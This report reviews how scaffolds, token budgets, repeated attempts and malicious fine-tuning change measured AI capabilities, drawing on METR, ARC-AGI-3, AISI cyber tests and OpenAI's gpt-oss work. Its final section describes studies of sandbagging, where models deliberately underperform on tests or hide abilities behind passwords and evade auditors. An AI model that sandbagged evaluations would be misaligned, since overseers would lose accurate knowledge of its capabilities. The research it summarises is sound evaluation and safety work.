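- *Chat* used OpenAI's own format for messages and tool calls.
- *All tools* added a browser, a file editor, image viewing and tools for structured reasoning, along with better prompts.
- *All tools + RM* had the model propose eight actions at every step. A reward model, which was a copy of the same model fine-tuned on 8,947 human ratings, scored the proposals, and the scaffold carried out the best one.

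Each agent could use 500,000 tokens per task, which METR intended to be at least ten times what an efficient solution needs. Scores had levelled off by that point.

GPT-4 straight from pre-training solved 5% of the tasks in the basic scaffold (±2, a 95% confidence interval), and the version that OpenAI released in June 2023 solved 30% (±6). This gain came from post-training, which changed the model's weights to turn a text predictor into an assistant, and it was about as large as the gain from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4. All of METR's scaffold work raised the released version's score to 38% (±6), but the increase was not statistically significant.

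The scaffolds may still have added something. If the two intervals were independent, the gain could be anywhere from about zero to 16 points. METR said its estimates might be too low because it could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's service, it left many obvious techniques untried, and OpenAI had probably optimised its model less for dangerous tasks than for the kind METR used. It said they might also be too high, since it had selected some of the tasks because an agent was already making progress on them, and it had spent only a day or two on prompts for the pre-trained model. METR tentatively concluded that dramatic gains are hard to get once a developer has competently fine-tuned a model to act as an agent, though it still expected substantial room for improvement.

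Switching scaffolds can also lower a model's performance. METR tried two public scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct built with the LangChain toolkit, and both did noticeably worse than the basic scaffold with the same model.

METR reports a model's time horizon, which is the length of task (judged by how long it takes skilled people) at which an agent succeeds half the time. It mostly uses two general scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. By 2026 some people doubted its measurements because Anthropic and OpenAI had put far more work into Claude Code and Codex, their scaffolds for software engineering. If those were much better than METR's scaffolds, its figures would be too low. METR compared the two sets of scaffolds in February 2026.

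| Scaffold | How it chooses an action | Prompting | Tuned for |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | The model takes one action, sees the result and repeats | Simple | No particular model |
| Triframe | One sub-agent advises on strategy, several propose actions, others compare the proposals, and the top-rated action goes ahead | Simple | Reasoning models in general |
| Codex | A loop like ReAct's, with a more sophisticated file editor | Elaborate, with to-do lists for long tasks | OpenAI's models |
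| Claude Code | A simple loop whose main agent can start sub-agents to search code or plan | Elaborate, with to-do lists for long tasks | Anthropic's models |

METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and in Claude Code, and GPT-5 in Triframe and in Codex. It estimated the uncertainty with a bootstrap, drawing many random samples from the results and recalculating the time horizon for each. Claude Code gave a longer time horizon than ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, so the two were about even. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, which leans towards Triframe, the general scaffold, but neither difference was significant. Earlier checks with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max also showed no major improvement from the companies' scaffolds.

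One possible explanation was that the specialised scaffolds ran out of tokens. METR had given Opus 4.5 a budget of 8 million tokens and GPT-5 a budget of 16 million in every scaffold. It also estimated what each agent would have scored with smaller budgets, and the score for Opus in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off by 8 million tokens. METR therefore repeated that measurement with 32 million tokens, and the preliminary result was nearly the same.

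A better explanation is that people mostly use these products interactively and check the agent's work as it proceeds, whereas METR's tasks involve no human. GPT-5 in Codex often finished with a short report offering to save its changes, though there was no user to reply. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code made a four-step plan, found at step four that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. In several other runs, it used most of its limited queries on an automated script that didn't print the answers. METR thinks that small changes, such as a prompt telling the agent not to give up early, could make both products moderately better at working alone.

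METR also compared each product with a fairly strong baseline, the general scaffold that seemed to suit its model better. Preliminary measurements suggested that this was ReAct for Opus 4.5 and Triframe for GPT-5. METR also read the runs in which the products did much worse than expected and found that the scoring program was rejecting some correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks. Without that check, Claude Code and Codex would have scored lower than they should have.

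These results support METR's use of general scaffolds for these two models, but the test was too imprecise to rule out a moderate difference in either direction.

### Larger differences

By contrast, when METR tested an earlier model, o1-preview (an early version of OpenAI's o1), a small amount of work on the scaffold substantially improved the agent's performance. Many of the remaining failures looked fixable. METR concluded that o1-preview did not exceed the best public model it had evaluated, but that it could not confidently put an upper bound on o1-preview's capabilities.

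*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared five models in three scaffolds under controlled conditions, with hypotheses registered in advance. GAIA is a set of questions for a general assistant that can require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. The study used 53 easier and 86 harder questions, with three attempts at each. The first scaffold was a standard ReAct loop. In the second, one role divides up the task, one carries out the parts and one reviews progress. In the third, the model writes a plan without using tools, then starts afresh and follows it.

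The table shows the difference between the best and worst scaffold on the harder questions. It has two columns because Anthropic's web-fetching tool sometimes returned an error code that the software could not read, which ended the run. The first column counts those runs as failures and the second excludes them.

| Model | Gap, all runs (points) | Gap without the faulty runs (points) |
|---|---|---|
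| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 | 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6 | 6 |

Opus scored 56% in ReAct and 84% in the three-role scaffold, a gap of 28 points. The runs that Starace left out may have involved harder questions, so the true gap could well be between 14 and 28 points. A more serious problem is that ReAct had a different web tool from the other scaffolds and no text editor, so part of its disadvantage may come from its tools rather than from how its loop works. The two planning scaffolds, which had identical tools, scored almost the same with Opus. Starace also turned reasoning off in every model to save money, and a scaffold that makes a model write out a plan may help less when the model already thinks at length before acting.

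Haiku's results are cleaner evidence that a scaffold's structure matters. Haiku solved only 22.6% of the easier questions in the plan-first scaffold, 23 percentage points below its best result and well below its score in the three-role scaffold, which has the same tools.

Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffolds. On the harder questions, Opus depended on its scaffold at least as much as the smaller Anthropic models did, though GPT-5.5 hardly depended on its scaffold at all. The better scaffold did not always cost more. Across the five models, ReAct averaged 22 tool calls per attempt at a harder question, while the plan-first scaffold averaged 6.4. Gemini in the plan-first scaffold had both the highest accuracy on those questions (86%) and the lowest cost per correct answer (23 cents). A new scaffold can therefore let someone with very little money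 get more from a model.

A scaffold that works well for one model can work badly for another. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor et al., 2026) tested agents on 39 tasks that required reproducing results from scientific papers using the original code and data.

| Success rate | Company's own scaffold | OpenCode | CORE-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 94.9% (Codex) | 84.6% | 51.3% |
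| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.7% (Claude Code) | 82.1% | 82.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.3% (Claude Code) | 82.1% | 100% |

CORE-Agent was the worst scaffold for GPT-5.4 and the best for Opus 4.6. With only 39 tasks the intervals are wide, and the reasoning settings differed in some of the comparisons, but the 44-point difference for GPT-5.4 is too large to be chance. (Both of those runs used medium reasoning.)

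Run records show that the scaffold changed the model's behaviour. GPT-5.4 read its answer from an image of a chart in 56% of runs in CORE-Agent, compared with 1% in Codex. Across all the agents, these readings were usually right when the original code had run cleanly, but only about half were right when the agent had given up on the code. Agents that found and fixed the cause of an error succeeded about 95% of the time, compared with 68% for those that rewrote the program from scratch. The agent chose the direct fix 82% of the time in Codex and 49% of the time in CORE-Agent.

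Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in both OpenCode and CORE-Agent, but it solved 12 of the 39 tasks in only one of the two. With the right scaffold for each task, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 would each have scored 100%. *ReCreate* (2026) reports a similar result for software faults. Of the 184 faults that one model solved in at least one of five scaffolds, it solved 147 in the best single scaffold and only 52 in all five. Some of this is luck, since five attempts in one scaffold would also solve more tasks than a single attempt. But an attacker who can tell whether an attack worked can try scaffolds one after another, without knowing beforehand which is right.

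### The same model on ARC-AGI-3

The largest differences appear on ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation's benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. An agent gets no instructions and has to work out the rules by playing. Its score depends on how many levels it completes and how many actions it takes compared with people.

In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the official ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard and 13.3% on the benchmark's 25 public games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the poor result to the official scaffold. The scaffold deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record of play exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and, instead of dropping old messages, used compaction, which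 replaces a long history with a summary. The score on the public games rose to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

OpenAI trains its models with both features and uses them in its products. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that its official scores leave out company-specific settings to keep comparisons between models fair. That rule is sensible for a leaderboard, but a threat assessment should include such settings because an attacker will use whatever works.

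ARC Prize now reports both kinds of result. In its Standard scaffold, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these figures for the model OpenAI released in September 2026:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost |
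|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

The scaffold made a difference of 80 points at low effort and 36 points at maximum effort. The adapted scaffold was cheaper at every effort level. The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100% in November, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

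This gap is entirely test-date shortfall, not growth after release. OpenAI's settings were already part of its products in July, and its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, already advertised the 99.9%. A tester who had only the standard scaffold at launch would have underestimated the model's score by about 37 points.

Claude Opus 5 is closer to a case of outsiders improving a model. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives an official ARC-AGI-3 score of 30.2% at release in July, measured at only one reasoning setting because testing time was short. NVIDIA later ran the model in AVO, an agent system with persistent memory and a supervisor that redirects the agent when it gets stuck, and scored 100% on the public games. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports almost the same score with an open-source scaffold that has basic tools and a searchable log.

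NVIDIA warns against treating the 70-point difference between its score and ARC Prize's as a direct measurement of what its scaffold added. NVIDIA used a different reasoning setting, and its agent could use a full coding system that the official test did not provide. The choice of games may also matter, although GPT-5.6 Sol scored only about five points higher on the public games. The scaffold probably accounts for most of the difference, but nobody has run the controlled comparison that would show how much.

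### Why the results differ

A new scaffold helps most when the old one lacked something the model needed. METR's general scaffolds already gave models tools, a record of past actions and plenty of tokens, which left little for Claude Code and Codex to improve. The standard ARC-AGI-3 scaffold did not provide memory, so a new scaffold could help more there.

*PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests a scaffold that writes every action and resulting screen of an ARC-AGI-3 game to a log, which the agent can search with its own programs. GPT-5.5 scored 24.0% (±2.0) in an ordinary coding scaffold without the log and 41.2% (±3.5) with it, averaged over five runs. When the model had the log but could only read files, it scored 23.1%, no better than without the log. A search command raised the score to 27.2%, Python to 38.3%, and the ability to write and edit files to 41.2%.

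The benefit depended on the game. In a maze where the agent moves two blocks at once, the log raised the score from 34.2% to 100% in all five runs. In games where the current screen largely shows how the puzzle works, both agents did well and the log added little. An average over a whole benchmark may therefore be a poor guide to a particular threat. Better memory might help greatly with an attack on a computer network that takes thousands of steps, but it would not help much with a short chemistry question.

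Performance also depends on how well the model fits the scaffold, and training can worsen that fit. Researchers from Huawei Canada and Queen's University tested this in *DCAS* by running open-weight models with about 30 billion parameters on SWE-bench Verified, with at most 100 turns per task. A model that Nebius had fine-tuned on records from the OpenHands scaffold scored 49.7% in OpenHands and 20.4% in the minimal mini-swe-agent. Another model, SWE-Lego, fell from 52.6% in OpenHands to 8.4% in OpenCode, below the 18.4% its base model scored in OpenCode before fine-tuning. SWE-Lego did so poorly simply because it wrote its tool calls in a format that OpenCode could not read, so in most runs the scaffold found no action to carry out.

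SWE-Lego was the only model that fell below its base. The other fine-tuned models kept some of the benefit of fine-tuning in every scaffold but lost much of it in some. *DCAS* describes the base models' scores as comparable across scaffolds, but one of them ranged from 29.0% down to 8.0%. The fine-tuned models still varied more in percentage points. A tester who had tried SWE-Lego only in OpenCode would have concluded that it could hardly program, but reading a few transcripts would have revealed the mistake.

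Training can also give a model some of the gains that a scaffold would otherwise provide. In the same study, the small coding model Qwen3-Coder solved 42.8% of the tasks when run in Claude Code. It solved 48.2% when the scaffold made it write a repair plan first, and 57.8% when the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the plan. The researchers then collected 576 successful repairs, each with a plan followed by its execution, and fine-tuned the model on them. The fine-tuned model solved 52.8% without a planning step, more than the original model had solved with its own plan. Adding the step back raised the score by 3 points, compared with 5.4 before fine-tuning. The step no longer helped a second version, fine-tuned only on the planning part of each record, which scored 53.8% without it and 53.2% with it.

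Some of the improvement may come from imitating a stronger model, GLM-4.7, which produced the 576 repairs. The skill learned in fine-tuning also transferred only partly to other scaffolds. Without a planning step, the fine-tuned model gained 10 points in Claude Code, where the training records came from, but only 3.8 in mini-swe-agent and 1.6 in OpenCode.

If developers regularly train scaffold techniques into their models, nobody can add up the gains from old techniques and apply the total to a new model, because its weights already contain some of them. This training probably helps explain why METR's simple loop did as well as Claude Code in 2026. Scaffolds still matter, though, because training that removes the need for one kind can leave a model more dependent on another. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, did badly on ARC-AGI-3 partly because OpenAI had trained it to work with its earlier reasoning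 available, and the official scaffold removed that reasoning.

Some useful scaffolding techniques also seem to remain undiscovered. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) compares two nearly identical prompts for an agent based on Codex. The changed prompt, called stop-and-report, improved average scores in all four ARC-AGI-3 configurations and in seven of eight comparisons on a set of mazes. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the score changes were small and mixed. Developer-written procedures still helped GPT-5.6 Sol, even though the model had the information and tools to devise such procedures itself. Stronger models may eventually do so, according to the study. For now, the improved agents used more tokens.

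### Old models in newer scaffolds

Most of the large differences above are between scaffolds that existed at about the same time, so they provide little evidence about later growth. No study from 2026 appears to have systematically run an old model on a fixed budget in the best scaffolds of each following year.

METR's 2024 experiment gives partial evidence of what scaffolds add to the same model. Its scaffolds followed about a year of scaffold development, and the later steps all used the June 2023 version of GPT-4. The results suggest that a year of one team's scaffold work added about 8 points, though the uncertainty range includes zero. Other teams may have made more progress in that year, and most of the tasks were harmless.

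In a second, shorter comparison, Fox and colleagues rescored earlier results on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, using the same 500-action limit and scoring rules for every agent. Claude Opus 4.6, which dates from February 2026, scored 39.0% in Arcgentica, a scaffold released with the benchmark in March, and 42.4% in PRO-LONG, a scaffold from July. The Arcgentica result is from a single run and the PRO-LONG result is an average of two. Scores vary a good deal between runs, so the 3-point difference may be due to chance. GPT-5.5 scored slightly lower in PRO-LONG (41.2%) than in the best earlier scaffold (45.1%).

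PRO-LONG needed less than a fifth of the tokens that the earlier scaffold had used with GPT-5.5, and its prompt was about 30 lines long instead of 600. The capability available to someone with a large budget had hardly changed in those months, but it may have risen considerably for someone with a small budget. A developer who tracks only the highest score on a leaderboard would miss that kind of gain.

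These two comparisons suggest that new scaffolds modestly improve the performance of a model that already has a good one, at least over a few months to a year. They are weak evidence for a safety margin because neither tested dangerous capabilities, and in both, the model stayed the same and only a handful of teams worked on the scaffold.

A proper experiment looks feasible for open-weight models, whose old versions remain available. The software in *DCAS* translates messages between a scaffold and a model, so a researcher can run almost any model in an unmodified scaffold. It worked with Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-swe-agent, but Codex froze after 10 to 18 exchanges and produced no repairs.

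## What fine-tuning and larger computing budgets can add

Once someone has written a good scaffold, others can copy it almost for free, but extra attempts, longer attempts and further training all require computing power. Training also requires access to the model's weights. How much an attacker gains from these methods depends on their budget and on whether they can tell a success from a failure.

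### Repeated attempts

If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, it fails k independent attempts in a row with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model succeeds at a task 2% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. A tester who makes only 12 attempts has a 78% chance of seeing no success. Even a model with a 22% success rate would fail all 12 attempts about one time in twenty, so a short test with no successes is weak evidence that an attacker who can try hundreds of times would also fail.

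The formula counts a task as solved if any attempt works, but repeated attempts help only someone who can tell which one worked. An intruder usually knows at once whether a stolen password opened the account. Someone with 100 proposed laboratory procedures, two of them correct, would have to test them one by one. Picking one at random would give a 2% chance of success, the same as a single attempt.

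The attempts also have to fail independently. An average success rate of 2% across many tasks can hide very different situations:

| How the 2% average arises | Share solved in 100 attempts |
|---|---|
| Every task has a 2% success rate | 87% |
| Half the tasks have a 4% rate, half are impossible for the agent | 49% |
| The agent always solves 2% of the tasks and never solves the rest | 2% |

In the last case, the agent makes the same mistake every time, so repetition doesn't help. An attempt can also affect later ones by changing how the target responds. Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of success and a 10% chance of setting off an alarm that ends the attack. Even with no limit on the number of attempts, the attacker has only a 17% chance of ever succeeding (0.02 / (0.02 + 0.10)).

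### What eight hours of computing added

Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction between targets in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*. They call an environment non-stateful if an attacker can start over after each failure, as when studying a copy of a program at home. A live login page is stateful because an attacker who guesses passwords may get locked out. Wei and colleagues assume that an attacker in a stateful environment gets one attempt.

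They then measured how far an attacker with little money could improve a hacking agent. The attacker had five "degrees of freedom":

- making more attempts at the same task
- allowing more rounds of action and feedback within each attempt
- having the model rewrite the task prompt after a failure, in light of what went wrong
- fine-tuning the model on records of its own successes
- having the model redesign the scaffold's workflow

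The attacker could not use a stronger model or expert hints, so that any gain would come from the model itself. The agent used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, an open-weight model, on exercises from a hacking competition for high school students. Wei and colleagues set aside 54 exercises for practice and 36 for the test. Before any improvement, the agent solved 58% of the test exercises in a single attempt of up to 20 rounds.

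A budget of eight hours on an H100, a processor widely used for AI, cost less than $36 and raised performance by more than 40% relative to the baseline, which puts the success rate above about 81%. Rewriting the prompt after each failure was the most effective method. It beat plain repetition because each attempt made use of what had gone wrong before.

Part of the gain comes from a looser definition of success, since the baseline allows one attempt and the improved score counts a task as solved if any of several attempts worked. That measure suits an attacker who can start afresh after a failure, which isn't possible in an attack on a live system. In stateful environments like these, attackers can use only the preparatory methods and longer attempts, and Wei and colleagues found that the preparatory methods use a lot of compute for what they add. The exercises were also easy, and the test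 set was small.

Fine-tuning on just 33 successful runs improved the agent's performance on exercises it had not seen. Doubling the number of passes through those runs made the model's attempts more alike, which raised its single-attempt score on the practice exercises but lowered its score over many attempts. A tester who fine-tunes a model for the best single-attempt score could therefore underestimate what an attacker could achieve with repeated attempts.

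Wei and colleagues compared their design with seven earlier evaluations, including those that OpenAI and Anthropic published for o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most of the seven allowed repeated attempts, between 3 and 30 per task. None included rewriting prompts after failures, self-training or redesigning the workflow. The researchers recommend that testers, at a minimum, raise the number of attempts and rounds until scores stop improving, and show that this has happened.

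### Where scores stop rising

The AI Security Institute (AISI) followed something close to this advice in 2026 and found that scores mostly kept rising as the budget grew. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March, reports tests that AISI ran with the security company Irregular. AISI gave models up to 50 million tokens per attempt and used compaction, as OpenAI did on ARC-AGI-3. Until late 2025, extra budget had rarely changed results, because models lost track of what they were doing. Newer models made productive use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget. They solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

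The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the hypothetical example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. On those figures, a tenfold drop in the price of a token would add about 18 points for an attacker with a fixed sum to spend, even if the model and scaffold stayed the same.

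Large computing budgets are affordable for an attacker with one target. The average attempt at the 50-million-token limit cost around $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60. Testers pay more because they have to run many tasks and make several attempts at each.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, looked more closely at where the curves flatten. They analysed AISI's results for ten models, released between April 2025 and April 2026, on 71 hacking exercises with five attempts at each. All ten were still improving at 50 million tokens, though the criterion for improvement was generous. A curve counted as still rising if its slope over the last doubling of the budget was at least 1 percentage point per tenfold increase, or about 0.3 points for the doubling itself. With 355 attempts per model, two more successes during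 that doubling are enough to meet the criterion. The result rules out a firm ceiling at 50 million tokens, but the remaining gain for any one model could be small.

AISI's harder test, The Last Ones, is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The limit was 100 million tokens, and three of five models were still improving when they reached it. The other two had levelled off, Claude Mythos Preview near the top and Claude Sonnet 4.5 apparently because the later steps were beyond it. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model finished the attack with less than 30 million tokens, so a test with a limit of 10 million would have recorded no completed attacks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* adds that the test is easier than a real attack because the simulated network has no defenders and the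 attacker starts with access to it.

Low token limits cut off the longest tasks first, because an agent needs more tokens for tasks that take a skilled person longer. This distorts estimates of a model's time horizon. For the best models, AISI estimates that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increases the length of task they complete 80% of the time from about 2 hours to about 14. A large increase is well supported, but the 14-hour figure is not, because the longest task in the suite takes 12 hours and only six take eight hours or more. In May, AISI had also said that without the lower limit the success rates were too high to calculate a time horizon at all.

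Larger budgets produced less even gains in other subjects. McFadyen and colleagues ran six models on five more benchmarks and compared the usual budget with a much larger one. The last column of the table shows the gain per tenfold increase in the budget, because some budgets were raised far more than others.

| Benchmark | Usual budget, tokens | Largest budget | Average gain, points | Gain per tenfold increase |
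|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The FrontierMath figure rests on only 12 problems. HealthBench scores hardly changed with a budget more than 600 times the usual size. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code or testing an exploit. The results for Humanity's Last Exam fit this explanation, with a gain of 15.5 points when the software showed the model whether each answer was right and 8.3 points when it did not. The hacking tests all provided such feedback, which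 is realistic for many attacks on computers. There may be no such feedback for a question about how to carry out an experiment.

Testers who want a model's highest score also have to try dividing the budget in different ways, both as one long attempt and as several shorter ones. When McFadyen and colleagues split the largest budget into ten shorter attempts, the share of exam questions that a model solved at least once rose from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath the same change added only 3 points, and three of the newer models did better with one long attempt.

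Newer models generally gained more from large budgets than older ones. A laboratory that keeps the same token limit for every new model, perhaps to make results comparable, will therefore tend to underestimate its models' capabilities by more each year.

### Worst-case fine-tuning

Anyone who holds a model's weights can train it further as well as run it for longer. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, its most capable open-weight model at the time, after trying to find out how dangerous a hostile owner could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls the method malicious fine-tuning. The developer trains the model to be as dangerous as possible, as an attacker might, and tests that version instead of the one it plans to release.

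Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who had strong technical skills, could collect specialised data and spend millions of dollars on computing, but could not train a comparable model from scratch. They first made a version that almost never refused a request. They then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results, to produce two specialists. The biology model trained with a web browser on questions about laboratory work, some of which asked it to find errors that o3 had inserted into published protocols. The cybersecurity model trained with a command line and a browser on 264 hacking exercises. The team kept professional-level exercises for the final test.

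OpenAI compared these models with three other companies' open-weight models and with o3, its own hosted reasoning model. The company had already judged o3 to be below its High threshold in both subjects.

| | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the fine-tuning | Large gains on many tests, partly because the model stopped refusing | Slight gain on professional exercises, within the margin of error |
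| Compared with o3 | One point better on one of OpenAI's four tests, worse on the other three; about equal on outside tests | Worse or no better on every test |
| Compared with other open-weight models | Usually the best, often by little | Not compared |
| Hardest test | Below human experts at finding errors in protocols | Solved none of the simulated network attacks without hints |

The cybersecurity training probably added so little because the released model never refused the hacking tasks, and because its failures were mostly general, such as using time poorly or giving up on a promising approach. OpenAI had already trained the model extensively as an agent. Browsing helped it make progress in only 4% of cases.

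Wallace and colleagues also tried larger inference budgets. Having many copies of the model vote on the answer did not improve results on one set of multiple-choice biology questions. On the professional hacking exercises, they estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of them. They thought that many attempts would be feasible for a well-funded attacker searching public code for flaws, but would deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

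OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either subject, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The argument is that fine-tuned gpt-oss is generally no better than o3, which is below High. Testing the fine-tuned model provides much stronger evidence than testing the released version, which scored zero on one biology test because it refused to answer. After training, the model beat the human experts on that test.

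It is still not an upper bound. Wallace and colleagues say that their training data were small and incomplete, with no examples of real, previously unknown software flaws, and that their scaffolds were simple. They had also removed some hazardous biological material from the original training data, and an attacker might put it back. (They doubted that this would be an easy win, since gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, which OpenAI had trained without the same filtering.)

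The comparison with o3 also has a weakness, which METR (2025) identified when it reviewed the method. o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, so the comparison depended heavily on the fourth. OpenAI had not published clear criteria for what would count as High, and it told METR that it had internal thresholds but did not share them. METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI adopted 9, including most of the urgent ones. The review covered only improvements that OpenAI could make within 14 working days. It also left out better-resourced actors, such as a biology company that heavily retrained the model and then published the new weights. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and OpenAI approved its text before publication, though METR says its conclusions did not change.

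The study also could not cover training methods that appeared later. In January 2026, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, continued to train the same model, gpt-oss-120b, on a single problem while it was trying to solve that problem. Each run cost about $500 and produced 25,600 attempts over 50 rounds, with the weights updated after every round. They set new records on almost all the problems they tried, in mathematics, programming and the analysis of biological data. On one task, writing fast code for an A100 processor, their code ran in 2,198 microseconds, compared with 4,531 for the best human entry.

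None of those problems was dangerous, and the method needs a score that shows gradual improvement, which many attacks don't provide because they either succeed or fail. But five months after OpenAI had used its best training methods on the model, outsiders spending a few hundred dollars per problem found a different way to get exceptional results from it. That counts as later growth rather than a shortfall in OpenAI's test.

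### Later open-weight releases

Few developers appear to have repeated OpenAI's exercise in full. The clearest later case is Inkling, an open-weight model from the American company Thinking Machines. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the company is focusing on customisation rather than beating the leading models on benchmarks, and that it immediately offered Inkling for fine-tuning on its own service. Users are therefore expected to fine-tune the model, so testing fine-tuned versions is especially relevant. The smaller Inkling-Small followed on July 30, according to Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026).

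Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* reports that the company fine-tuned variants of both models to comply with harmful requests and ran them on its tests for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. The variants remained comparable to existing open-weight models. The company presents the study as an attempt to find worst-case capabilities, but the training it describes is aimed at refusals. The paper does not mention specialised training in biology or hacking like OpenAI's, and it gives no budget or scores. The result therefore supports the narrower claim that Inkling's refusals were not hiding much greater ability on these tests.

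Both companies also relied on comparisons with existing open-weight models. OpenAI did not fine-tune those models, so it probably underestimated them and overstated the relative danger of its own model, which is an error on the side of caution. But relying on such comparisons can still be unsafe, because a long series of releases that each add very little risk can together reach a dangerous level. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and say that developers should also consider absolute risk.

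### Hidden abilities and new ones

The biology results for gpt-oss partly reflect knowledge the model already had and showed once it stopped refusing, and it may also have learned something new from practice at finding errors in protocols. Both effects increase what an attacker who can afford the training can get the model to do. But drawing out a hidden ability usually takes far less data and money than teaching a new one, so more people can do it, and a tester who misses a hidden ability makes a much larger error.

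Nobody can tell whether an elicitation method has found all of an ordinary model's hidden abilities, because nobody knows what they are. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, solved this problem by deliberately hiding abilities. They trained models to answer as well as they could when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. The score with the password shows the true ability, so the researchers could try to recover that ability without the password and measure how close they came.

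Fine-tuning on a few high-quality examples of the task was often enough to recover the full ability. It also tended to restore other abilities that the researchers had locked, even those locked with a different password. This is good evidence that fine-tuning drew out abilities the model already had rather than teaching it new ones, since a handful of examples in one subject cannot teach a model another subject.

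Fine-tuning was less reliable without good examples. Testers who can only grade a model's answers can use reinforcement learning, which often worked but sometimes failed. This method needs occasional successes to reward, and a model that closely imitates a weak one may never succeed. Good examples are hardest to get for tasks that no available expert can do, which are also the tasks where a hidden ability would matter most.

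In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues tested a password lock that is harder to break. Besides ordinary password-locked models, they built some using circuit-breaking, which disrupts the model's internal processing when the password is missing instead of teaching it to imitate a weaker model. They compared prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering, in which a researcher adjusts the model's internal signals as it runs.

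| | Multiple-choice questions | Writing code, circuit-broken model |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Recovered the hidden ability | Failed |
| Activation steering | Failed | Failed |
| Fine-tuning | Recovered it | Recovered it |

Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning wherever testers have the necessary access, and found that combining methods helped. An outside tester who could only send prompts would have judged capability correctly on the multiple-choice questions but badly misjudged it on the code. A good result on an easy format therefore does not guarantee that the same elicitation will work on an agent task.

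These locks simulate sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. A model might do this without any researcher's help. *AI Sandbagging* (van der Weij et al., 2024) showed that GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, when told to, could score lower on questions about dangerous subjects while their scores on harmless ones held up. This result doesn't show that either model is inclined to sandbag unprompted.

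In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. One team prepared five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and a second team could not reliably identify which. Every method based only on reading a model's answers failed when the model imitated a weaker one well enough. Training was more successful, and a single correct demonstration of the task was enough to restore the sandbagging models' full performance. But training sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score afterward did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

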